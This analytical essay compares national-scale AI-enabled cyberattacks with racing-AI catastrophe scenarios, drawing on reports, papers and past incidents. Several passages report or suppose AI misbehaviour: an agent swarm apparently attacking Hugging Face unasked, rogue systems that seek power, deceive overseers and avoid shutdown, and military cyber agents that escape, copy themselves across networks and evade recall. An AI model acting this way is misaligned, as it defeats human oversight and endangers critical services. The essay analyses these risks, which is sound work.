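# AI-enabled hacking as a national catastrophe, and how its plausibility compares with racing-AI scenarios

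## National-scale failure and racing-AI scenarios defined

AI-enabled hacking is the use of artificial intelligence to break into computers, or to disrupt or damage what they run. Current AI systems can find flaws in software and write malicious code, and criminal groups and attackers tied to governments already use them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The larger worry is that people could use these tools to cause a national-scale failure, meaning the loss of an essential service such as power, payments, water or communications across much of a country for days or longer.

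Can AI-enabled hacking cause a national catastrophe? And how plausible is that compared with the catastrophe AI safety researchers discuss more often, in which companies or governments race to build stronger AI and deploy it before it is safe?

The second question combines three questions, which are whether one catastrophe is nearer, worse or more likely than the other. "Nearer" is a claim about dates. In November 2026, the headline of *Cyber chief*, a notice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on the subject, put AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. An attack within two years may still do little damage. "Worse" is a claim about the size of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report* makes that sort of claim when it calls loss of control over AI a risk of "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".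 "More likely" is a claim about probability, and it has no meaning without a stated period and level of harm.

An invented example shows how timing, likelihood and severity can rank two threats differently. Suppose a cyberattack costing $10 billion has a 5 per cent chance of happening in any given year, starting now, while a disaster killing most people has no chance of happening for ten years, then a 10 per cent chance over the following ten. The attack is nearer and also likelier, at about 64 per cent over the 20 years. But the disaster is so much worse that someone could accept both points and still spend all their money on preventing it. The 64 per cent also applies only to a $10 billion attack. An attack that killed most people would be far less likely, and a fair comparison has to use the same level of harm for both threats.

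### A ladder of severity

Five rungs are enough for most of the arguments.

1. A costly incident. WannaCry, a worm (malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself), did roughly $1 billion of damage in 2017, by the estimate of Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*.
2. A $10 billion event. NotPetya, a worm that Russia aimed at Ukraine the same year, cost about that much on the same reckoning.
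3. A $100 billion event. Hurricane Katrina was one. No cyberattack on record appears to have come close, though Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions of the two worms could have, and GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* equates the figure with a blackout over about 100 million people for roughly a week.
4. Mass death. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths as one mark of a catastrophic risk, with severe disruption of the global social and political order as another.
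5. A loss from which a society does not recover. The Norse settlements in Greenland vanished in the fifteenth century and never came back. For humanity as a whole the usual term is existential risk, which Chin defines as a threat to humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the plainest case.

National-scale failure has no fixed rung because its cost depends on the size of the country. The week-long blackout on the third rung costs about $1,000 per person. At that rate, a nationwide blackout of the same length would cost a country of ten million people around $10 billion. Costs surely don't scale exactly with population, but a small country could fully meet the definition of national-scale failure at a tenth of the cost of the third-rung blackout.

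The first three rungs are measured in dollars and the fourth in deaths, and the two measures can rank the same events differently. Two cases that Chin describes for another purpose show this. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, US share indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, wiping out almost $1 trillion of market value on the way down, but nobody died. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and infected 17 others. The crash ranks above everything on the third rung by dollars, but below the letters by deaths. Dollar figures can also mislead, because a fall in share prices that reverses within half an hour is a very different loss from a trillion dollars of wrecked equipment.

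The harms an analyst excludes matter as much. Halstead and Righetti count lost revenue, reduced consumption, repairs and insurers' costs, but exclude health and geopolitical effects because these are harder to quantify. Their measure therefore omits China's 2015 theft of security-clearance data on millions of Americans, regardless of the data's value to Beijing.

Official thresholds for catastrophe also vary, so two people using the word may have in mind events that differ in size by a factor of a hundred or more. California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risk, sets its threshold at $1 billion in damage. Halstead and Righetti point out that OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage. NotPetya caused about $10 billion, ten times the first threshold and a tenth of the second.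 Surveys about AI as a whole tend to define catastrophe by deaths instead.

### From intrusion to the loss of a service

ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) reported that, in the NCSC's latest annual review, attackers got in by one of four routes in 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations: an application open to the internet, phishing (messages that trick the recipient), misuse of a valid account, or a remote-access service. None of the four requires a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Even intrusions linked to states often used flaws for which a patch already existed, according to *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, in which the British technology trade body techUK summarises the same review.

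To cause a national failure, an attack has to spread beyond one compromised machine. Attackers can move through a network by hand or use a worm. A fast worm needs a good exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to take control of a machine. WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked them in April 2017, and both worms were spreading within three months.

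The payload, the part of the malicious software that does the intended harm, may then encrypt, wipe or corrupt data, or act on physical equipment. Stuxnet, a worm built to attack industrial control systems, reportedly damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, forcing the plant to take them out of service.

After that, the damage can spread without further action by the attacker. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) warns of a "cascading cyber crisis", in which linked attacks spread rapidly. In a power grid, the cascade is partly physical. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's in which attackers needed to take down only 10 per cent of the generators they targeted to cause a widespread blackout. Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that small failures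 in complex, tightly coupled systems can combine into a disaster even though each part seems to work as intended.

This stage does not require an attacker. The UK Cabinet Office's risk scenario for telecoms, *Cyber attack – telecommunications systems*, notes that misconfiguration, accidents and software failures could cause similar disruption. Accidental outages are therefore good evidence of how failures spread once they start, but they are no evidence of whether an attacker could get that far.

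The last factor is recovery, which is central to the definition of national-scale failure because hours of disruption do not qualify. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that halted it after seven hours. The Melissa worm of 1999 clogged networks with traffic but did not damage data, and Halstead and Righetti expect recovery from worms of that type to be quicker than from worms that do. To keep services down across a country for a week, an attacker has to break something slow to replace, or keep attacking while engineers who now know about the attack work to restore service.

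An attack can stall at any of these steps, so the number of intrusions is a poor guide to the number of failures. The NCSC reserves its top category, "national cyber emergency", for attacks that cause sustained disruption of essential services or affect national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. In the year to August 2025, it supported the response to 429 incidents and classed 204 as "nationally significant", a label that covers incidents much less severe than national-scale failure. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reported that none reached the top category.

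### Ordinary IT and operational technology

Information technology (IT) stores, processes and moves data for uses such as email, payroll, customer records and payments. Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps, breakers and refrigeration. Just after Christmas 2025, attackers targeted a heat and power plant and several renewable generators in Poland. The Polish authorities likened the attempt to arson, according to an NCSC director quoted by IT Brief UK.

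An attacker can stop a physical service without touching OT, because a firm that cannot take orders or payments may have to stop work even though its machinery still works. The UK government cites the recent attacks on the retailers Marks and Spencer and the Co-op, which caused major disruption to the businesses and the people who rely on them. But attacking OT is a more direct way to cut off power or water, and it can also break equipment.

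Operational technology (OT) is in one way the softer target. Operators may be unable to patch older systems, some of which cannot support modern security controls, and the energy sector still runs equipment that was never designed to go online. But Halstead and Righetti argue that attacks on critical infrastructure require a much broader set of abilities than a worm does. For a worm, one hard task, developing the exploit, holds most people back.

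### Kinds of attacker

States attack to spy, to coerce and to prepare for war. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a lecture in which the head of the NCSC said that his agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem in the year to May 2026, and that it believed around 75 per cent of them had links to states. Criminals want money, so they usually have a reason to keep the victim functioning and able to pay. Ideological groups, including terrorists, may want the damage itself. Lone individuals have had motives ranging from curiosity to spite.

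Halstead and Righetti instead sort human attackers by capacity, using definitions from the research organisation RAND. The head counts are rough and come from their own small survey.

| Level | Typical attackers | The most they can mount | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | About 1 million |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
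| 3 | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million | 100–1,000 |
| 4 | Some leading cyber states, such as North Korea and Iran | 100 people of varied skills, a year, $10 million | 10–50 |
| 5 | The most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, $1 billion | About 5 |

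The last column explains much of the concern about uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with AI than without it. If AI let actors at the second level do the work of the third, the number of actors capable of that work would rise about a hundredfold. Not all of them would necessarily want to do it, but between 1998 and 2005 individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems, until better security stopped most of them.

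The table has no row for AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out many steps toward a goal with little human direction. An agent may attack something without anyone having told it to. It has the skill of its underlying model and whatever budget its operators gave it or left within reach, and it cannot be threatened with prison.

### Malicious use, loss of control and the race

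Malicious use, or misuse, is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of those responsible for them, in ways people cannot readily stop. The *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control more narrowly, as systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. If an agent attacked a company for a weekend before its developer shut it down, that would arguably meet the broader definition of loss of control but plainly not the report's.

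The same experts name three conditions for the severe version. The system must be capable of undermining human control, it must have a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and people must have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. They add that someone could deliberately design or instruct an AI system to undermine control, out of malice or because they believe less human control would be good. The resulting loss of control would also be a case of misuse.

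In a racing-AI scenario, competition pushes companies or states to build or deploy powerful AI before it is safe, and catastrophe follows. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. Chin describes another path, in which rivalry over AI raises tension between states until some trigger, which could be almost anything, starts a war. In that case the AI may work exactly as its builders intended. This differs from a catastrophe in which an unsafe system escapes, though one race could produce both. Neither requires an attacker, and Chin avoids the phrase "threat modeling" for AI risks in general because it implies that there is one.

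"Malicious use" describes what people intended, "loss of control" describes how the system behaved, and "racing AI" describes why anyone was using it in that condition, so a single event can be all three. Chin mentions an AI race that ends with an authoritarian regime using AI to attack an autonomous weapons system. In a fuller hypothetical example, two states compete to field AI agents for cyberwar, the class of weapon that *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) warns about. One state cuts testing short because it fears falling behind. Its commanders order an agent to cut power to a single port. The agent does so, then spreads to the power grids of four other countries and evades every attempt to recall it. The order is malicious use, the spread beyond the order is loss of control, and the shortened testing makes the event a racing-AI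 scenario.

NotPetya already followed part of this course without AI. Its makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, but it did severe harm around the world. Because it followed fixed code, defenders could study it once they had a copy. They would have much less to study in advance if the weapon were an agent that works out its next step as it goes.

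## The arguments and threat models of security analysts and AI safety researchers

Security analysts who warn of a national-scale failure usually begin with the people who would want to use a weapon that works out its own next step, rather than with the weapon itself. AI safety researchers tend to begin with AI systems and the competition to build them. These starting points lead to different threat models, which are stated accounts of who or what causes harm, by what steps, against what target and with what result.

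### The argument from misuse

The security analysts' case fits into three premises and a conclusion.

1. People and governments that want to do serious harm already exist.
2. AI cuts the skill, time and money they need.
3. Many essential systems have poor security.
4. Therefore a catastrophe requires no new goals in machines and no further breakthrough in AI.

In February 2026 the news outlet Axios asked seven former senior officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled cyberattack would look like. Several of the answers in Axios' *The Big One* concern water and electricity. Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, fears that AI will help adversaries get into sensitive systems faster, turn off the power and perhaps disable the backups as well, which would make an outage last longer. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber policy official, worries about hospitals. Michael Hayden,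 a former CIA director, was the most definite of the seven. He called an attack on an unprecedented scale "assured", perhaps within one year, perhaps five, and named Russia as a possible culprit because he thinks it is more desperate than China.

Jen Easterly, former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, comes closest to the argument set out above. In her view, AI scales up existing weaknesses, such as insecure software and automation that people trust too much, and makes attacks harder to tell from normal operations. She does not think it creates entirely new cyber risks.

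Kevin Mandia, founder of the security firm Mandiant, disagrees with the gloomier experts mainly about how widespread an attack would be, and less about whether one is possible. He expects "the big one" to hit a few targets or a single industry, because it makes no sense for an attacker to use its best resources on everything at once. But his list of candidates includes utilities, communications and healthcare, and losing just one of those could be a national-scale failure.

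Two of the seven described dangers other than deliberate destruction. Paul Nakasone, who led both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command, pointed out that states know the United States would answer a direct attack, and not necessarily only in cyberspace. But a state that had broken into systems critical to food and water might accidentally cause an outage if it lost control of an AI agent there. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, worries that leaders who rely on AI to interpret an attack that AI is also carrying out could become confident enough to order a drastic response. Axios reports that the group generally considered escalation by accident no less likely than a deliberate strike. An argument about deliberate misuse alone therefore covers only part of what these experts worry about.

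The argument's stated premises are hard to dispute, but two of them were true well before modern AI. Hostile governments and badly defended utilities both existed in 2017, and no cyberattack since then appears to have come close to costing $100 billion. Either AI changes a great deal, or the argument leaves out something that has been holding attackers back. Nakasone attributes the restraint to fear of retaliation. That fear restrains states, which have the most skill and so probably need AI's help least. People with little to lose usually lack the skill, so the conclusion is not very persuasive unless AI gives some of them an ability close to that of a state.

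If many people could use AI to hack at a catastrophic scale, a few of them surely would. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, open their chapter on malicious use with Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995 in the hope of bringing about the end of the world. The attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. They argue that once many people have access to a dangerous technology, a single one of them can cause devastation, so the risk depends on the least restrained person and hardly at all on how restrained people are on average.

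That reasoning applies less well to hacking than to poisons and pathogens. A new pathogen can spread worldwide before anyone has a vaccine, whereas engineers can often isolate a network and restore it within days. One determined hacker with a good AI model may well break in somewhere, but keeping the power off for a week takes much more work. The misuse argument seems simple because it leaves out the steps after the break-in, and most of the AI help described in its premises comes before those steps.

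If attacks became easier, Mandia's case for expecting a narrow strike would also weaken, since an attacker with plenty of exploits has less reason to save them. The case would still have some force, because defenders everywhere soon learn about an exploit that is used widely.

### The argument from a race

The AI safety researchers' case has more steps.

1. Companies and states compete to build the most capable AI, and competition shortens testing.
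2. The systems keep growing more capable.
3. Some of them pursue goals that their developers did not intend.
4. They act through computers, so they can reach whatever computers control.
5. The damage may be irreversible.
6. Therefore competition can end in catastrophe even if nobody intends any harm.

In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues covered most of these elements separately, dividing catastrophic AI risk into malicious use, an AI race, accidents within organisations, and "rogue AIs" that people cannot control. They thought a race would lead to unsafe deployment that was in nobody's interest. Companies would put profit ahead of safety and hand over more and more work to machines. Armies would adopt autonomous weapons and AI for cyberwarfare, and accidents could then escalate before anyone could intervene.

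Their account of rogue AI explains where the unintended goals come from. A system might pursue a flawed objective to an extreme, or its goals might drift as its surroundings change. It might seek power, which is useful for almost any goal, and deceive its overseers in the process. Because of the race, such a system is in use before anyone has made it safe.

Hacking had an odd place in this scheme. The paper's summary lists bioterrorism, the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents, propaganda, censorship and surveillance as the specific risks of malicious use, and puts cyberwarfare under the AI race. Many security analysts focus on a criminal or terrorist who uses AI to attack a power grid, but the summary has no separate entry for that threat. Hendrycks and colleagues did say at the time that AI was not yet advanced enough to contribute to every risk they discussed.

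*AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, presents the categories as a dated story. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025), a hostile but detailed essay, quotes the passage in which US defence officials begin to take earlier hypotheticals seriously. They wonder whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead could make one side so good at cyberwarfare that its opponent would be "blind and defenseless". They also worry that some AI systems may go rogue, but they keep going because they believe that stopping means losing to China.

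The story then splits into two endings, both set in 2030. In "Slowdown", as Lindsay summarises it, safety regulation leads to an enormously beneficial AI. In "Race", a superintelligent AI, far beyond human ability, spreads across the galaxy and humanity dies out, apart from a few people it keeps as something like pets in an imitation office. Cyberattacks play a secondary part in the story. The ability to carry them out is one reason the race seems worth running, and fear of a rival's hacking helps keep the officials from slowing down. Security analysts would recognise that fear, but they treat the attack itself as the catastrophe, whereas in the story it is a motive for the race that leads to a larger one.

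### Amodei's case for pacing

By 2026 the argument had reached Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading developers and the maker of the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for companies to improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks this would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed it, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares trying to fix their faults to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

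Two things changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which he thought had made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes a longer trend in which models went, in four years, from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei fears that within a year a more capable swarm could hijack the whole internet as a botnet, a large set of machines under common control.

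His plan has three parts. Each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-level access, much as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this alone. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He believes even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

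The plan keeps part of the race it is meant to slow. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei as wanting democracies to have as large a lead over autocracies as possible, because the lead gives them room to slow down. That reasoning has some merit, but if a lead makes the country holding it safer, the country behind has every reason to catch up, and it then faces the same pressure to shorten testing.

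Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers built and how they tested them. Loss of control depends on how carefully developers train and inspect the system, and on whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. On this view, both dangers depend on decisions at the same few companies. That is roughly right for a model that its developer runs on its own machines, but much less so for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's supervision.

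In the same essay he outlined a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists its main provisions, including risk assessments before training, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop the next. US congressman Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and that the law should ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

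Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, also wants to go further than Amodei. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, so a domestic slowdown cannot achieve it. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research, but as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Both accept the race argument, but they disagree about how much time safety needs and whether rivals would ever agree to allow it.

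### From strange behaviour to irreversible damage

It has recently become hard to deny that AI systems pursue unintended goals outside contrived tests. The argument that this behaviour leads to irreversible damage is much weaker. Amodei himself writes that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident and that the economic damage was minimal.

Chin notes that arguments for a sudden AI takeover typically leave out the physical steps that would lead to catastrophe. They rest instead on two general ideas. The orthogonality thesis is that a system can combine high intelligence with almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different goals have reason to take some of the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. Together, these ideas suggest that a superintelligent AI would seek power by default. Chin had to borrow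 a fictional story, in which an AI makes bioweapons and builds drones, to be able to draw a causal diagram.

The standard reply from defenders of these scenarios is that someone playing chess against a far stronger opponent can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. I think this is a fair answer to a demand for exact details, but it assumes that the AI would be far stronger, which is a large part of what is in dispute. It is also little help in judging the next few years, when an AI might be better than people at finding software flaws but much worse at keeping itself supplied with money, electricity and hardware.

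The number of steps in each argument also matters. Five steps that are each 80 per cent likely, given the ones before, have a combined probability of about 33 per cent. The misuse argument has hidden steps of its own, so its brevity helps it less than it seems to. It does have an advantage in repetition, because many attackers can try every year, and an unlikely attack may eventually succeed if people attempt it often enough.

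Both arguments depend on computers being easy to break into. A rogue AI system that acts through networks faces the same defenses as a criminal hacker, at least until it is capable enough that those defenses can't stop it.

### Cyber weapons that resist containment

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar warn of autonomous cyber weapons that states build on purpose and then cannot contain, a danger that falls between the two arguments. They argue that three fields have neglected these weapons. In their account, AI safety researchers show that catastrophe is conceivable without saying how it would happen, military ethicists have concentrated on physical "killer robots", and mainstream cybersecurity research treats AI as an incremental aid to attackers and defenders.

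States already threaten each other's infrastructure because this is a potent means of coercion, so a military AI agent would probably target electricity, fuel and water. Small powers without nuclear weapons might have a further reason to build such an agent, because it could retaliate even if an enemy had killed their leaders or cut them off from the internet. Dubber and Lazar call this a cyber "dead hand". Fear of falling behind would then push states to deploy these weapons before testing them fully.

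A rogue robot soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, but a rogue program that escaped during an operation or from the laboratory would need neither. It could copy itself across many networks or run in pieces on machines in different countries. Seizing one machine would not stop it, and defenders could never be certain that they had found every piece. This scenario does not require superintelligence. People give the program its hostile purpose, as in the misuse argument, and they rush because they are competing.

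Dubber and Lazar go a little too far when they say that AI safety researchers have largely ignored this path. Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned of automated cyberwarfare in which accidents outrun human control. What the later paper adds is a mechanism, along with answers to some obvious objections:

- AI agents may be too brittle to work without supervision. The reply is that network traffic follows precise formats, so a program has far less to interpret than a robot on a battlefield. WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world with no ability to adapt at all.
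- AI models are large, and defenders might notice copies moving. Dubber and Lazar cite four data breaches in which hundreds of gigabytes left networks without timely detection.
- States could ban such weapons. But hacking tools are cheap and deniable, and a state cannot show an exploit to inspectors without destroying its value. Code also leaks in a way that uranium does not.

The paper concedes that, as of 2025, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous weapon of this kind. The component that would reliably steer an operation from start to finish was still only a technical possibility. The conduct of OpenAI's agents in 2026 makes that gap look smaller.

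*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, on why a swarm of AI agents would be harder to sustain in the wild than an ordinary botnet. Hijacked devices cost a criminal almost nothing to keep, but AI agents need a model and a lot of computing power. Lee calls this dependence a leash that defenders never had on a botnet. The provider of a commercial model can watch the activity and cut it off. Nobody can do that with an open model, but somebody still has to pay for the computing.

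A state could pay for the computing power and own the model, so these needs would barely constrain the weapon while it remains under orders. Once it escapes, it has to run on computing power that it can steal without the owners noticing. Dubber and Lazar admit that delays and limited bandwidth between scattered machines would slow it down. They regard these as engineering problems that mean a lag of a few years behind current capability. They may be right, but the claim that such a weapon could not be removed depends on solving those problems.

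It is also unclear whether states would want a weapon they cannot recall. A threat coerces only if the state making it can hold back when the other side gives in. The dead hand is the exception, because it is designed not to be recalled. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the NSA for offensive AI cyber operations. If accurate, this shows that a state wants to use AI for hacking, but not that it is willing to take people out of the process.

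### AI as a normal technology

Sceptics resist choosing between misuse and race scenarios. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor popularised the view that AI is a "normal technology", which will spread and do harm roughly as earlier technologies did, slowly enough for institutions to adapt. On this view the best protection is resilience, the ability to take damage and recover. If staff can run a waterworks by hand, it will keep going whether a criminal, a foreign army or a runaway AI agent has wrecked its computers.

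Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and international relations at the Georgia Institute of Technology, puts the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. By AGI he means a single system that exceeds human ability in every mental task. He argues that computers do not care about anything and cannot make moral or institutional commitments, so people must still make judgements about goals and values. He expects trouble from more ordinary sources, including officers who trust automation too much, governments that miscalculate because they expect too much of AI, and perhaps a financial crisis when the investment boom ends.

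Even if Lindsay is entirely right about AGI, only the most extreme part of the race argument fails. Most of Dubber and Lazar's argument still holds. So does the misuse argument, because an AI system that is good at hacking could help someone black out a region without exceeding people at everything. Lindsay's worry about misplaced trust in machines is very close to what Inglis told Axios.

Resilience has a similar limit. It suits outages, where engineers can restore or rebuild what failed. It would do far less against an adversary that adapts faster than engineers can make repairs, and offline records would not help if a rogue AI system used biological weapons. The claim that resilience handles both risks therefore holds for less severe scenarios but is doubtful for those involving mass death, which concern AI safety researchers most.

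Dubber and Lazar recommend much the same measures as the sceptics: separate networks, manual overrides, and backups that do not depend on computers. But they also observe that security guidance has included these measures for years, and that operators often fail to adopt them because of cost, complexity or misplaced confidence in existing defences. Even if the measures would work, they do not handle the risk when operators so often go without them.

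### Who gains from each argument

Lindsay points out that the AI companies that would profit most from AGI also ask for safety rules, which would burden smaller competitors. Defence contractors gain from the prospect of China or Russia winning the race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he notes that Anthropic was winning that competition when Amodei called for a slower pace, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. Karpf also asks whether the industry should police itself, even if its concern is sincere.

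A slowdown that applies equally to every developer tends to keep the leader ahead, and Amodei says openly that a coordinated one would spare developers from "sacrificing commercial advantage". But self-interest does not explain the whole proposal, because a law that let governments block a company's models could also hurt Anthropic's business considerably.

Security vendors also have a commercial motive, but that alone does not predict which side they take. In Sabin's article, people at two vendors, Doppel and Ivanti, said that swarms of AI agents could already do serious damage. People at two others, iVerify and Expel, thought the takeover of the internet nearly impossible or "far-fetched". If the motive creates a bias, my guess is that it favours alarming but familiar threats, because vendors can sell protection against those but not against human extinction.

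Greg Notch of Expel complained that anyone can invent endless science-fiction plots if they never have to show how the concept becomes reality. He was talking about Amodei's forecast, but the complaint applies equally to the attack Hayden considers assured, since Axios doesn't explain how that would happen either. Commercial interest is a good reason to discount an unsupported prediction from any of these people, but not to reject a premise that others can check.

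### The two fields compared

Chin classifies AI risks along seven dimensions, and a cyberattack and a sudden loss of control have the same classification on five of them. For instance, both involve a competent AI rather than a malfunctioning one, and both follow a fairly direct path from cause to harm. They differ in intent, because a loss of control need not be deliberate, and in who acts, because a person or an AI can carry out a cyberattack. A war that grows out of an AI race is quite different from both, because nobody intends it, the path to harm is indirect, and much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the race.

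The two fields therefore differ more in their habits than in the mechanisms they describe. The table gives the typical positions, but individuals in both fields depart from them.

| | Security analysts | AI safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Known attackers and badly defended systems | AI systems whose abilities outgrow human control, and the competition to build them |
| Adversary | States, criminals, terrorists | Often no human enemy; the AI system itself |
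| Unit of harm | Services lost, length of outage, money | Deaths, permanent loss of control, extinction |
| Time horizon | Now to about five years | From a few years to decades; *AI 2027* ends in 2030 |
| Preferred evidence | Past attacks and the motives of known groups | Capability tests, trends, theory and, since 2026, incidents involving AI agents |
| Remedy | Better defences, backups, the threat of retaliation | Slower development, outside evaluators, international agreement or a ban |

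## What past cyberattacks and outages have cost

The attacks on record have been much milder than the scenarios security analysts describe. The two best-documented blackouts caused by hackers both happened in Ukraine. In December 2015, attackers linked to Russia broke into three regional power companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers for one to six hours. They also disabled some of the devices that controlled substations remotely, but the circuit breakers still worked, so engineers drove out and closed them by hand. A year later, another attack cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for roughly an hour.

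Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half of the US East Coast's fuel. In May 2021 it stopped pumping for about six days after criminals infected its business computers with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, though as far as anyone knows, the criminals never reached its controls. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Thousands of filling stations ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill up.

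The attack on Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025 was more ambitious but achieved less. It hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant with almost half a million customers during a spell of snowstorms, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team. The attackers wanted only destruction, but SecurityWeek reported no disruption to the electricity supply. Experts still disagree about who did it. CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security firms ESET and Dragos pointed to a different group (The Hacker News, 2026).

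In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the same campaign had also hit a second heat and power plant. Public accounts had left out this plant for about eight months, even though the attack was closely studied.

The attack on French supermarkets in October 2026 did affect the public. The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* reported that somebody tampered overnight with the refrigeration controls of about 700 stores, setting off long defrost cycles. Some units stayed at 50°C for around six hours, and some caught fire. NDTV Profit's *France Supermarkets Hit By Cyberattack As Hackers Raise Fridge Temperatures To 50°C* (2026) quoted Intermarché's chief executive, who thought the attack could cost tens of millions of euros nationwide. One of his store managers in Normandy threw away €3,000 of food and had his equipment running again the same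 day. If the 700 stores lost €10 million in total, the average loss was about €14,000 per store.

A cyberattack shut down refrigerators in French supermarkets. Danfoss, the equipment's manufacturer, told the news agency AFP that most of the affected equipment no longer received security updates, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026). Hundreds of shops had the same weakness, so one method worked on all of them. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* found no confirmed evidence that AI was involved.

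### Attacks on companies and their customers

Attacks on ordinary IT have cost far more. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* reports that WannaCry reached 150 countries in May 2017, forced British hospitals to cancel operations, and cost about $8 billion. Halstead and Righetti use roughly $1 billion for the same attack, but their study with Lukosiute, *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026), puts the high end at $10 billion. NotPetya spread to at least 65 countries the next month, and the shipping line Maersk took about ten days to rebuild its network after being hit.

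Change Healthcare handles claims and payments for a large share of American hospitals and pharmacies. Ransomware took it down in February 2024, and some services stayed down for weeks. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that no cyberattack has yet caused a national-scale failure, because part of an essential service stopped working across a very large country. But the attack disrupted billing more than care, and most patients could still get treatment. No attack has yet deprived people across much of a large country of power, water, communications or medical care for a week.

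A cyberattack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, for about five weeks from the start of September 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades such events, put the cost at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) and counted about 5,000 affected organisations, many of them suppliers. Smaller attacks hit two British retailers earlier that year. Marks and Spencer's operating profit fell by an estimated £300 million, and the Co-op lost more than £200 million in sales, according to The Business Times.

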